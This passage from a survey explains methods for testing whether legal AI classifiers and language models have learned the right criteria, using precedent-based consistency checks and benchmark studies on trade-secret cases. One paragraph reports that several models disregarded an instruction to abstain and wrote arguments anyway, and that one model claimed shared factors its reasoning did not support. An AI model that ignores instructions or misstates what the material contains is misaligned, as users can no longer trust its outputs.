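Steging and colleagues turned these experiments into a general method for evaluating a model's "rationale", their word for the knowledge that could justify its decisions. They compare the method to unit testing, where programmers test one component at a time against known answers.

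1. Measure the model's accuracy on ordinary test cases, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge of the field to design dedicated test sets, each aimed at one element of the criterion.
3. Run the model on these sets and compare its outputs with the correct ones.

The method requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works for any kind of model. A low score in the third step is strong evidence that the model has not learned the condition being tested, but a high score is evidence about that condition only. The dedicated tests for the welfare benefit covered just two of its six conditions.

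In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij made the repair a fourth step, in which they retrain the model on cases designed to correct any fault that a dedicated test reveals. They tried this on the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Legal experts had already broken the article down into 32 factors (recurring kinds of fact with legal significance), grouped under five issues. The article is violated only if all five issues hold.

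The researchers generated 5,000 artificial training cases from this structure. They scored the networks on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The original network scored 99.49 on ordinary cases, but 93.09 and 94.94 on the dedicated tests for the two most complex issues. They then generated new training data in which every case without a violation failed on exactly one issue, as in type B data. Training on this data raised the two scores to 98.34 and 99.08, and slightly raised the score on ordinary cases. In the welfare example, by contrast, type B training lowered accuracy on type A claims when data was scarce, from about 99 to 96 percent with 2,400 cases.

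Real archives are smaller and messier than this, so further experiments used as few as ten training cases, omitted some facts, or reversed facts at random without changing the verdicts. The repair helped most when the training set was small. It also helped when facts were missing, and when less than about 30 percent of the facts were reversed.

### When nobody can list the conditions

The method works only if the checker already knows the conditions. Bench-Capon was explicit that without prior knowledge of the benefit, no one could have told that the four conditions the networks had found were incomplete. The fair-trial experiments used worse data but still assumed complete knowledge of the law. Steging and colleagues admit that where such knowledge exists, the written-out structure would outperform the network.

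Bench-Capon tried to get around this by training a network in reverse, from decisions to features, to find out which features affect the output. If a feature's value came out far from 0.5, it was probably important. "Spouse" came out at 0.995, but two of the noise features stood out more than the claimant's sex. Distance came out at 0.56 and patient type at 0.409, even though together they make up a whole condition. This was to be expected, because only the combination of the two matters. Successful claimants may live near or far, and their spouses may be either kind of patient.

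In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging and colleagues tried two newer techniques. SHAP divides responsibility for an output among the input features. LIME makes small changes to a case and fits a simple model to how the output responds. SHAP exposed the fault in the network trained on 2,400 type A cases. Sex and patient type were missing from the 20 most influential features, and distance had about as much influence as noise. In the network trained on 50,000 type A cases, SHAP showed that distance and patient type both had a strong influence, so the network appeared sound. Yet it scored only 64 percent on the patient-distance test, which showed that it was using the right features in the wrong way. Even where SHAP revealed a fault, a checker would have to know that sex and patient type should matter to recognise that their absence was a problem.

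However, a checker needs less prior knowledge than it first appears. A correctly granted claim satisfies every condition, even those the checker doesn't know about. The checker can therefore change one feature of a granted claim and ask an experienced official whether it should still succeed. Changing a claimant's age from 70 to 20 would have exposed the first fault in Bench-Capon's networks, and changing an in-patient who is 10 miles away into an out-patient would have exposed the second. The official only has to decide the altered claims, which people can often do without being able to state the rule.

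This is still a lot of work, with 64 features to change in each claim, and it can miss conditions. A claimant who paid all five contributions can lose one and still qualify, so the checker would find the contribution condition only by removing two or by starting from a claimant who had paid four. The official's judgement may also be wrong or inconsistent.

Later work by the same researchers tested language models, again using an explicit criterion. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, generated puzzles about witnesses. For example, Alice says that the train is late, and Bob says that Alice is lying. The puzzle instructs the model to believe witnesses unless there is testimony that they are lying, so it should not believe Alice. If a third witness says that Bob is lying, it should believe Alice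 again. A program can generate such chains at any length, along with the correct answers. On chains of up to 25 witnesses, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was right about 54 percent of the time, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 52 percent. Far more capable models have since replaced it. A more important limitation is that the puzzles state the rule, so they test whether a model can apply a criterion but not whether it can find one from cases.

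The correct labels for real court decisions may be unclear. At the European Court of Human Rights, a Chamber of seven judges hears most cases first, and a few go on to a Grand Chamber of 17, which can decide differently. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) treated the Grand Chamber's view as correct, so the right label is uncertain for every case that never reached it. They trained language models on the facts of fair-trial cases, handling the uncertain labels in nine ways.

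On the same kind of scale as before, models trained with the Chamber's decisions left unchanged scored about −5 on Grand Chamber cases and 14 on Chamber cases. Models trained only on Grand Chamber decisions scored about 19 on Grand Chamber cases and 0 on Chamber cases. The exact scores are unreliable because there were only 34 Grand Chamber test cases and results varied widely between training runs. But the choice of labels clearly affected the models' behaviour, and a dedicated test set needs a correct answer for every case.

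Courts publish reasons for their decisions, which can partly take the place of a list of conditions. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three senior law students graded language models' written assessments of 22 European Court of Human Rights cases against the court's own assessments. Three language models also graded assessments by the same procedure. This method doesn't require anyone to write out the law as logic, but it evaluates only the reasons a model writes down, and the model's decision may not depend on them.

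Another way to check a model is to compare its decisions with earlier cases. *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with a fortiori case-based argumentation* (2023) presents a method that justifies a classifier's decisions by citing precedents from its training data, or from its earlier predictions if the training data is unavailable. For some tests against precedents, the checker needs to know only which side each factor favours.

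## Testing a classifier's decisions against precedents

An official who can't list the conditions for a benefit can often still say whether each fact helps or hurts a claim. For example, another year of contributions helps, and more savings hurt. This is enough to test a model trained on the office's past decisions. If the office granted one claim, the office and the model should both grant any claim that is at least as strong in every respect. Lawyers call this reasoning a fortiori, Latin for "from the stronger".

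### Horty's two models of precedent

The philosopher John Horty developed a formal theory of precedential constraint, which is how earlier decisions force the outcome of a new case or leave it open. The theory describes a case by its factors, recurring kinds of fact that favour one side of a dispute. A set of decided cases is called a case base. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues that courts are best thought of as building up a shared ordering of reasons, in which some outweigh others, rather than as making and modifying rules.

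Prakken and Ratsma take the examples in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* from US trade secrets law. The plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant got the secret by deception (p1), if the plaintiff took security measures (p2), or if the defendant bribed an employee (p3). The defendant's case is stronger if the plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders (d1) or if anyone could work it out by taking the product apart (d2). Suppose that the plaintiff won a case in which p1, p2 and d1 applied.

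Horty's result model uses only a precedent's facts and outcome. Let P be the factors favouring the winner in the precedent and D those favouring the loser, and let P′ and D′ be the factors favouring the same sides in a new case. The precedent forces the same outcome if the new case has every factor in P and no opposing factor outside D, that is, if P ⊆ P′ and D′ ⊆ D.

In the reason model, the court also states a reason R, a set of factors from P that it considered strong enough to outweigh everything in D. The first condition then becomes R ⊆ P′. Here is how the precedent bears on four new cases.

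| Factors in the new case | Result model | Reason model, if the stated reason was p1 |
|---|---|---|
| p1, p2, p3, d1 | plaintiff must win | plaintiff must win |
| p1, d1 | open | plaintiff must win |
| p2, d1 | open | open |
| p1, p2, d1, d2 | open | open |

In the last case, the court can use d2 to distinguish the precedent. But under the reason model, if it finds for the defendant, its reason must include d2, because p1 already outranks d1 under the precedent.

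A precedent settles fewer new cases when the court's reason is unstated. With three possible factors on each side, there are 64 possible cases. This precedent settles eight of them if the court named p1 as its reason, but only four under the result model. Training labels come without reasons, so *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) uses the result model to treat training examples as cases. A checker who does the same will miss some errors. If the court decided on deception alone, a classifier that rules against a plaintiff who has only p1 and d1 is wrong about the law, but the result model doesn't count this as a violation.

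The result model can also handle the many facts that come in degrees, such as age or income. A precedent then binds only if the new case is at least as favourable to the earlier winner on every scale. The choice between the two models may not matter for such facts. *Modifying the reason model* starts from Horty's surprising finding that the reason model became equivalent to the result model when it was extended to graded facts.

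### The checking procedure

Van Woerkom and colleagues illustrate the graded version with judgements of a convict's risk of reoffending, assuming that risk falls with age and rises with prior offences. If a 30-year-old with five prior offences counts as high-risk, a 24-year-old with ten must too. A case base that labels a 35-year-old with five prior offences low-risk and a 40-year-old with three high-risk is inconsistent, because each case forces the other to have the same label.

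A checker can apply this to any classifier with two possible outcomes.

1. Choose the features that describe a case, and record which side each one favours.
2. Build a case base from the training labels, the model's outputs, or both.
3. Count the cases for which some other case forces the opposite outcome.
4. Take decided cases, make them stronger for the side that won, and run the model on these variants. Any change of outcome is a violation.

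The choice of case base in the second step determines what the count means. Using the training labels alone tests whether the office followed its own precedents. Comparing the model's outputs with the labels tests whether the model follows the office, and using the outputs alone tests whether the model is consistent with itself. In the fourth step, no official has to decide the altered claims, because the directions already determine the answer. If the model granted a claim from someone with £2,000 in savings, it should grant an otherwise identical claim from someone with £1,000.

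Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) proved in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* that a case base is consistent exactly when it fits some classifier that obeys the a fortiori principle over all possible cases. One pair of conflicting outputs is therefore enough to prove that a model does not obey the principle.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A model that grants every claim is consistent with itself. A model that ignores a condition, as Bench-Capon's networks ignored age, is also consistent, because it treats a claimant of 20 like one of 70. Comparing outputs with the training labels could expose that fault, but only if the training data contains a refused claim at least as strong as the one the model wrongly grants. Type A data contains very few such refusals. The fault is far easier to find with a dedicated test set, if the checker knows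 enough to build one.

### How consistent are real datasets?

Prakken and Ratsma turned three public datasets into case bases. The datasets record which customers of a fictional telephone company cancelled their subscriptions ("Churn"), which mushrooms are poisonous, and which applicants a master's programme would admit. They calculated each feature's correlation with the outcome to decide which side it favours. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeated this and compared it with logistic regression, which estimates the influence of all the features together. They then added the data on reoffending, tort law and welfare benefits.

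The table gives the percentage of cases whose outcome no other case contradicts. The figures in brackets are the number of landmarks, van Woerkom and colleagues' term for cases whose outcome no other case forces. The landmarks alone force every outcome that the whole case base forces.

| Dataset | Cases | Directions from correlation | Directions from regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 7,010 | 59.2% (1,259) | 95.6% (6,009) |
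| Admission | 500 | 80.2% (41) | 91.2% (90) |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8% (23) | 100% (23) |
| Reoffending | 5,873 | 8.1% (88) | same |
| Reoffending, relabelled by a rule | 907 | 100% (6) | same |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 98.6% (18) | same |
| Welfare benefit | 99,988 | 71.1% (634) | 48.5% (462) |

These percentages can make a dataset look worse than it is, because one odd case may contradict thousands of ordinary ones. Prakken and Ratsma, who kept duplicate cases, found only 48 percent of the Churn cases consistent, but removing the worst 11 percent made the rest fully consistent. In Admission, 80 percent of the cases were consistent, and removing 16 of the 500 made the rest fully consistent.

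The reoffending data are the extreme example. They come from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial program used across the United States to assess a person's risk of reoffending. Each label records whether the person reoffended within two years. Two cases cause much of the inconsistency. One is a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences who did not reoffend, and his case contradicts those of 1,765 people who did. The other is a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences who reoffended, and her case contradicts those of 2,296 people who did not.

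Van Woerkom and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect consistency here, since one person's conduct sets no precedent for anyone else's. To test this explanation, they kept only age and prior offences and relabelled the cases by a rule that predicts reoffending for people aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors, and anyone with more than three priors. On those two features, consistency rose from 4.2 percent with the original labels to 100 percent with the new ones. The test therefore suits labels that record decisions much better than labels that record what later happened.

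Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A case-based-reasoning analysis of the COMPAS dataset*, used the COMPAS program's own outputs as the case base. Its recommended levels of supervision were highly consistent, but its risk scores appeared highly inconsistent. The researchers argue that the scores appeared inconsistent because the dataset lacks important features that the program uses. If so, two people who look comparable in the data may have differed in those missing features. Anyone who finds a violation of precedent must therefore check whether the data include every feature the model used.

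High consistency can also mislead. Van Woerkom and colleagues take the rise in consistency from 59.2 to 95.6 percent on Churn as a sign that regression finds better directions. But the share of cases that are landmarks also rose, from 18 to 86 percent. With the new directions, most cases have no other case that forces their outcome, so the test can compare few cases and will find few conflicts. A checker should report the share of landmarks alongside consistency.

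### Facts that count both ways

The tort and welfare labels come from explicit rules applied without error, so every violation in them is a false alarm. These false alarms arise because some facts do not always favour the same side. Under Dutch tort law, breach of a statutory duty can make an act unlawful, which helps the injured person, but it also brings in the condition about the duty's purpose, which can defeat the claim. Across all 1,024 possible cases, the breach is slightly more common where there is no duty to repair, so both statistical methods treat it as counting against the injured person. This produces 14 violations, in seven pairs of cases that differ only in whether there was a breach. In each pair, only the breach makes the act unlawful, so the injured person wins the case with the breach and loses the one without it.

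Distance lowers consistency more in the welfare data, because whether it helps or hurts depends on the type of patient. Its correlation with the outcome was 0.001 and its regression coefficient was −0.01, so the two methods gave it opposite signs even though both values were close to zero. They agreed on the sign of every other feature, so this disagreement explains the difference between 71.1 and 48.5 percent consistency. When van Woerkom and colleagues removed distance, patient type and sex, and set a single pension age of 60, consistency was 100 percent.

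The result model assumes that each fact counts in the same direction whatever the other facts are. Everyday reasons often break this assumption. Van Woerkom and colleagues cite an older example in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but together may be a reason to go. A checker who knows about such a combination can allow for it, for instance by testing claims about in-patients and out-patients separately. But the checker must then know part of the criterion, and the method was attractive because it seemed to require knowing only the direction in which each fact counts.

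Van Woerkom and colleagues suggest that it might be better to take the directions from the model itself when the purpose is to explain it. This would reveal where the model departs from its own general tendencies, but not whether those tendencies are wrong. If a model had wrongly learned that higher savings help a claimant, the checker would adopt that direction and not detect the error.

In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) train a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes/no questions such as "is the age at most 21?", and describe each case by the questions whose answer is yes. Their method does not use directions. A default outcome applies unless a past case makes an exception to it, and a more specific case can make an exception to that exception. On the reoffending data, this method predicted about 66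 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 67 percent for an ordinary decision tree.

On welfare claims, the method scored 99.5 percent, again almost the same as the tree. But these were type A claims, so the score does not show that the method had found the right criterion. Paulino-Passos and Toni did not set out to test whether it had.

### Justifying a decision by citing cases

Precedents can also help someone examine a single decision. Prakken and Ratsma set up a debate between a proponent, who defends the classifier's output, and an opponent. The proponent first cites a past case with the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible. The opponent can point out a difference or cite a case that went the other way. The proponent then has to explain why the difference does not matter.

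In one precedent, the defendant had used deception and the plaintiff had taken security measures. The plaintiff won, despite having disclosed the secret to outsiders and although the information was obtainable elsewhere. In the new case, the defendant bribed an employee, the plaintiff again took security measures and disclosed the secret, and the product can be reverse-engineered. The classifier predicts that the plaintiff will win, but the precedent does not force that outcome.

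The opponent objects that this case involved no deception, and that reverse engineering is a new factor in the defendant's favour. The proponent replies that bribery is a similarly improper way to get a secret, and that a product anyone can take apart is much like information obtainable elsewhere. With those two substitutions, the precedent would force the outcome in the new case.

The user learns which assumptions the justification depends on and can reject them. The basic method does not settle whether bribery is equivalent to deception, which is a legal question, but designers can add a hierarchy of legal concerns to help answer it. Prakken and Ratsma state clearly that the debate does not show how the classifier reached its output. A classifier that relied on the plaintiff's postcode could receive the same defence.

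In the experiments, the debate usually ended at once, because for 92 percent of the Churn and Admission cases, and nearly all the mushroom cases, some precedent with the correct outcome had no relevant differences from the case. The proponent also had many equally good precedents to choose from, on average 77 per case for Churn and 106 for Admission, so which one a user sees is fairly arbitrary.

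Precedents are more useful for checking a classifier's predictions if they support correct predictions more often than mistakes. For Admission, a precedent without relevant differences was available for 95 percent of correct predictions and 69 percent of incorrect ones, though the second figure is based on few mistakes. For the full Churn data, the figures were 97 and 94 percent. A user who saw such a precedent in the Churn data would have learned almost nothing about whether the prediction was right, because the case base was so inconsistent that it could provide one for either answer.

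On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the best Churn classifier scored 0.89 on consistent cases and 0.72 on inconsistent ones. Warning users when precedents conflict could therefore help them decide when to trust a prediction less.

### When precedents conflict

Horty's models assume that the case base starts out consistent. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, show what happens when it isn't. In one trade secrets case, the plaintiff had taken security measures and won, despite having disclosed the secret and although the product could be reverse-engineered. In another, security measures and deception favoured the plaintiff and only reverse engineering favoured the defendant, yet the defendant won. A third case with all four factors would have to be decided for the plaintiff under the first precedent and for the defendant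 under the second.

Courts resolve such conflicts with information beyond the facts of the case. In common law systems, a lower court's decision does not bind a higher court, and a later decision may overrule an earlier one. In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) also account for decisions made *per incuriam* (in ignorance of a binding precedent), which lose their authority. They use a logic that represents each case with its court and its place in time to determine which precedents still bind. They have not yet tried this theoretical framework on a real classifier.

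An archive of precedents may span a change in the law. If a benefits office became stricter in 2015, its older grants will contradict its newer refusals, and a model that correctly follows the new practice will appear to violate hundreds of precedents. The checker therefore needs the dates of the decisions and some information about which ones the office still stands by. A majority vote among conflicting cases, which worked best for Paulino-Passos and Toni, could give the wrong answer because the outdated decisions may outnumber the current ones.

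### Cases that no precedent forces

If no precedent forces the outcome of a case, the model passes the test whatever it decides. The share of such cases depends on how many features the files contain. Suppose each feature is an independent yes/no fact with even odds. A new case is then at least as strong as a given precedent on any one feature with probability 3/4, and on all n features with probability (3/4)ⁿ. For 10 features, that probability is about 6 percent. For 64, the number in Bench-Capon's files, it is about one in 100 million, so 1,200 granted claims would together force the grant of only about one new claim in 80,000.

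Real features are seldom independent, which helps make cases comparable. The mushroom data have 22 features, yet all but 23 of the 8,124 cases have an outcome that another case forces. A checker can make still more cases comparable by leaving out features that seem irrelevant. But if an omitted feature does affect the decision, leaving it out will create false violations, as missing features apparently did for the COMPAS risk scores.

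*Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning*, a master's thesis, also reports that a fortiori reasoning leaves a significant number of new cases undecided, and proposes combining it with a similarity measure. This would give answers for the undecided cases, but weaker ones, because it again requires deciding which similarities count.

Another response is to add precedents where the existing ones leave the outcome open. Van Woerkom and colleagues used an automatic logic solver to search for a possible case that the case base did not decide. They labelled it by the known rule, added it to the case base and searched again. For the simplified welfare benefit without distance, patient type or sex, they repeated this until the case base forced an outcome for every possible claim. By then, 19 landmarks were enough to decide them all. An office with no written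 rule could put the solver's cases to an experienced official instead. The procedure may not finish, because the official's answers may conflict, or because a feature with no upper limit, such as the number of prior offences, may always leave another case open.

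## Language models asked to distinguish trade-secret cases

Under Horty's result model, a precedent stops binding as soon as one fact in the new case is worse for the side that won the earlier case. In court, however, the side relying on the precedent will reply that the difference does not matter. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested whether language models can identify which differences between two trade-secret cases still matter after that reply.

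### HYPO and CATO

The test builds on two earlier programs that generated arguments from cases. Kevin Ashley, who co-wrote the study, described the first, HYPO, in 1991. It compared trade-secret disputes along "dimensions", kinds of factual difference that favour one party or the other. It also set the pattern for a three-step argument in which the plaintiff cites a precedent, the defendant distinguishes it and cites another, and the plaintiff distinguishes that one.

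Vincent Aleven's CATO (1997) was a program that taught students to argue this way. It describes every case with a fixed list of 26 factors. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) gives the full list. CATO also arranges the factors in a hierarchy. Factors are evidence for more abstract concerns, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, and these concerns bear on legal issues, such as whether the information was a trade secret. The hierarchy lets a lawyer argue that two different facts are evidence for the same concern.

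### When a distinction is significant

Zhang and colleagues turn CATO's ideas into exact rules for comparing a current case with a precedent. A factor is a distinction in either of two situations:

- It favours the side that won the precedent, and the current case lacks it.
- It favours the side that lost the precedent, and only the current case has it.

These are exactly the differences that release a court from a precedent under the result model.

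Each link in the hierarchy is strong or weak, and a path from a factor to a concern is strong only if all its links are strong. A factor with a strong path gives the concern "effective support". A factor with a weak path also gives effective support, unless an opposing factor in the same case blocks it with a strong path to the same concern.

A lawyer can downplay a distinction if the other case contains a different factor that favours the same side and effectively supports the same concern. If the other case has no such factor, the opponent can emphasise the distinction. One factor can bear on several concerns, so both moves may be possible at once. A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and nobody can downplay it.

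In the study's example, Company A is suing a former employee and had no basic security measures, which favours the defendant. In the precedent, Company B won a similar suit. It had taken extensive security measures, which favours the plaintiff, but had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement, which favours the defendant.

The first task is to find the distinctions. Company B's security measures are one, because they helped the winner and Company A has none. Company A's lack of security is another. The waiver is not a distinction, because it hurt Company B, which won anyway, and its absence can only help Company A.

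The second task is to judge the role of a single distinction. All three facts bear on the concern about efforts to maintain secrecy. Company A has no other fact showing such efforts, so the defendant can emphasise Company B's security measures and Company A cannot downplay them. Nor can Company A downplay its own lack of security by pointing out that Company B's waiver was careless too, because the waiver has only a weak path to the concern, and Company B's security measures have a strong one that blocks it. The precedent therefore contains no effective support for the defendant on this concern.

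The third task is to list all the significant distinctions, and here both are significant. The answer would change if Company B had taken no security measures, because nothing would then block the waiver and Company A could use it to downplay its own lack of security.

### What the models scored

Zhang and colleagues generated 253 problems for each task, with four factors in each case, and used a program to work out the right answers from the rules. The models received lists of factors instead of stories, along with the definitions, a procedure and a solved example. For the second and third tasks, they also received the full hierarchy. Five of the six models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the sixth was a non-reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3.

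| Model | Finding the distinctions | Judging one distinction | Listing all significant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 100% | 30.04% | 0% |

Missing one path in the hierarchy is enough to make a model's list wrong. In one problem in the study, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, had to determine whether it mattered that the two parties' products were identical. It found nothing comparable in the precedent, but the defendant there had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supported the same legal issue through another concern.

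The study's title comes from its finding that models generally wrote more on problems they got wrong. When judging one distinction, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (words or pieces of words) for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones, though Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly less when it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models fall into unproductive loops, but hard problems would produce the same pattern, because they take longer and cause more mistakes. Comparing the two versions of Qwen3 gives better evidence about the value of reasoning, and the version that reasoned did far better.

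### What the scores measure

The prompt gave the model the facts that matter, whom they favour, which concerns they serve and when a difference counts, which is nearly everything that an official with a folder of stamped claims would have to discover. Each problem had a single precedent, so the model had no set of decisions from which to learn a criterion. The task therefore tests whether a model can apply stated criteria, and a low score does not show that it is bad at finding them.

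A list with even one missing or extra factor counted as wrong. This strict scoring could explain most of the fall in accuracy for Qwen3 with reasoning. If a pair of cases has four distinctions and the model judges each correctly 78.66 percent of the time, independently, it will get about 38 percent of the lists right, compared with the 34 percent it actually got.

Strict scoring alone cannot explain GPT-5's result. GPT-5 misjudged 7.9 percent of single distinctions, and two cases with four factors each have at most eight distinctions between them. At that error rate, even if no list contained more than one error, at most 63 percent of lists would be wrong. GPT-5 should therefore have got at least 37 percent right, but it got 23 percent. Either it judged distinctions less accurately when it had to handle them together, or the problems were harder, which is possible because the researchers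 generated separate problems for each task.

The wording of the prompt may also have lowered some models' scores. Under the formal rules, a lawyer can downplay a distinction only with a factor that favours the same side. The prompt printed in the study's appendix calls for "alternative effective support" in the other case but omits the same-side condition. Read literally, it would let a lawyer use Company B's good security to downplay Company A's lack of it, which makes no sense as a legal argument. The solved example may have made the condition clear, and Qwen3's published reasoning does look for support on the same side.

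The rules are only a theory of legal argument. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether practising lawyers would pick out the same distinctions as the program, and suggest involving more legal experts in future work.

### Arguments from cases with nothing in common

Distinguishing cases well includes recognising when a precedent offers no analogy. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues asked eight models available in May 2025 to write HYPO's three-step argument. In 30 of the problems, the current case shared no factor with either precedent. The researchers prompted the models to output a set phrase and stop if they found no common factors.

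GPT-4o stopped in 87 percent of these problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B in 57 percent and Llama 4 Maverick in 50 percent. The other five models usually wrote an argument anyway, and three of them did so every time. Most of the facts they cited were in the cases, so a reader who checked only for invented facts would have missed the problem. In one failure, a DeepSeek model's reasoning included the instruction to stop if there were no common factors, but its answer claimed that two factors were present in both cases.

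However, two cases can share no factor and still support an argument. In one of the study's examples, the plaintiff in the precedent won with no factor in its favour, despite having disclosed the information in negotiations and in public. In the current case, the plaintiff took security measures, the defendant used invasive techniques, and no factor favours the defendant. Under the result model, the current plaintiff must win because its case is stronger in every respect. A real court would probably not have decided the precedent that way, but the example shows that the test measures obedience to an instruction more than legal judgement. The quoted failures are still failures, since none of them contains this argument.

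When the cases did share factors, the same models seldom invented any, but they left out many. In the standard version of the task, they included between 42 percent (GPT-4o-mini) and 85 percent (GPT-4o) of the available factors.

### Newer models and whole judgments

The models that scored low on significant distinctions were from 2025 and worked through a long calculation in text. A model that can write and run programs can do the task easily, because a short program can apply the rules without error. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well AI systems can do the task in late 2026, although none of the later tests described here repeats it. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) reports a related approach, in which a language model extracts the factors and a symbolic method reasons with them. On artificial credit-card applications, this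 approach beat the baseline only when the new case had many factors.

Real judgments are written in prose, so a model must first recognise the factors in the text. Zhang and Ashley trained probes on the activations of three small models, and the probes identified almost perfectly which of CATO's factors a short passage expressed. But a classifier that used only words and word pairs did nearly as well, so the result does not show that the models represent the legal pattern separately from its usual wording.

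GPT-5 did very well when it had whole documents. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave it an exercise that 61 US federal judges had done earlier, with the parties' briefs and the full text of every case the briefs cited. The question was whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the damages for a car accident. A Wyoming court had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, and its two precedents had chosen the state where both parties lived. In every run, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the answer that the experiment counted as correct, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time.

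GPT-5's 200 runs covered only eight versions of one dispute, and the correct answer depended on two facts, the court and the place of the accident. The test could still show when a model used the wrong criterion. GPT-4.1, an older model, always chose the law of the parties' home state, which was right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming, so it scored 50 percent.

Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota law allows only one answer. One side relied on *Peters*, in which a Hawaii court applied Hawaii law rather than the law of the parties' home state, partly because the parties had bought insurance from a Hawaii car-rental agency. One human judge chose Kansas law partly because the parties had rented the car there. In an opinion that Posner and Saran print, GPT-5 called *Peters* "distinguishable and not controlling" but did not say how the cases differed. Checking only outcomes would not reveal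 this omission.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal with one of two precedents, which disagreed on whether a conviction required proof that the defendant had specifically directed aid towards the crimes. GPT-4o upheld the conviction significantly more often when the precedent supported it, whereas 31 federal judges showed no significant tendency to follow the precedent. GPT-4o worked from a summary because the full judgment was too long for it. Each precedent stated its own rule, so this too was a test of applying a criterion.

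Tests on real judgments have given mixed results, often for reasons that have little to do with analogy. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models 236 US Supreme Court opinions and asked which earlier decisions each one overruled. GPT-5 answered correctly for 71 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 73 percent. GPT-5 scored 82 percent on opinions since 1954 but 35 percent on those before 1882. The opinions state what they overrule, so the task tests how well a model reads long and sometimes archaic texts. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) extends the question to precedents that a later court distinguished or criticised, but again the court has already drawn the distinction and the model has to recognise it.

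Predicting the outcome of an appeal comes closer to using precedents. Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found in *AnnoCaseLaw* that adding the court's passages about relevant precedents to the facts barely improved predictions by GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro in negligence appeals. But the models did not have the precedents themselves, and the two that were asked to summarise cases from their citations could rarely do so. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), however, found in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* that supplying material on the court's doctrine, including illustrative precedents, brought models' outcomes and reasons closer to the court's in 13 freedom-of-assembly cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The newer models may have been trained on some of these cases, but that would not explain why the extra material helped.

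### What past decisions do to models of late 2026

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a past case's facts from the effect of its recorded outcome. They wrote 65 borderline requests under nine public policies, such as Airbnb's refund rules. In one request, a guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. They paired each request with three past cases that were near-copies of it. In some sets the facts clearly called for approval (for example, there was no hot water at all), and in others they called for denial (for example, the guest had left the tap running). The researchers then switched the recorded decisions without changing the facts.

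The results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the study's main model, can be compared with what a fortiori reasoning would require if the past cases were binding. The comparison is rough because some near-copies differ from the request in kind as well as in strength. The model approved 51.5 percent of the requests when it was given no past cases.

| Past cases shown | Recorded decision | If the past cases were binding | Requests approved |
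|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the request | approved | must approve | 76.7% |
| Stronger than the request | approved | open | 40.0% |
| Weaker than the request | denied | open | 32.1% |
| Stronger than the request | denied | must deny | 6.4% |

The approval rates are most extreme where binding precedents would force an outcome, so the model's behaviour partly resembles a court's. The second row is an exception, because approvals fell below the rate without past cases even though approving a stronger request is no reason to deny a weaker one.

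The larger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, responded differently. Yao and colleagues found no tendency in either to follow the recorded decisions. This is defensible, since the prompt told the models to apply the written policy and some of the recorded decisions were wrong. But the facts of the past cases still affected both models. With no decisions shown, Opus approved 19 to 41 percentage points fewer requests after seeing past cases that deserved approval than after seeing past cases that deserved denial. For Sol, the difference was 27 to 41 points. The models may have inferred what the borderline request lacked from the cases that clearly deserved approval, or those cases may simply have made it look weak by contrast. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

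Three human annotators judged a sample of the requests using only the policy, and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with them in 94.9 percent of its decisions when it saw no past cases. When a search tool supplied similar cases with correct decisions, agreement with the annotators fell by about 15 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and about 20 for Opus.

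## Telling comparison with examples from use of a rule

Researchers have tried to find out whether a model decides new cases by comparing them with past ones or by applying a rule. To do this, they have used cases where the two methods give different answers. They have also tried to trace a model's answers to the training examples that led to them.

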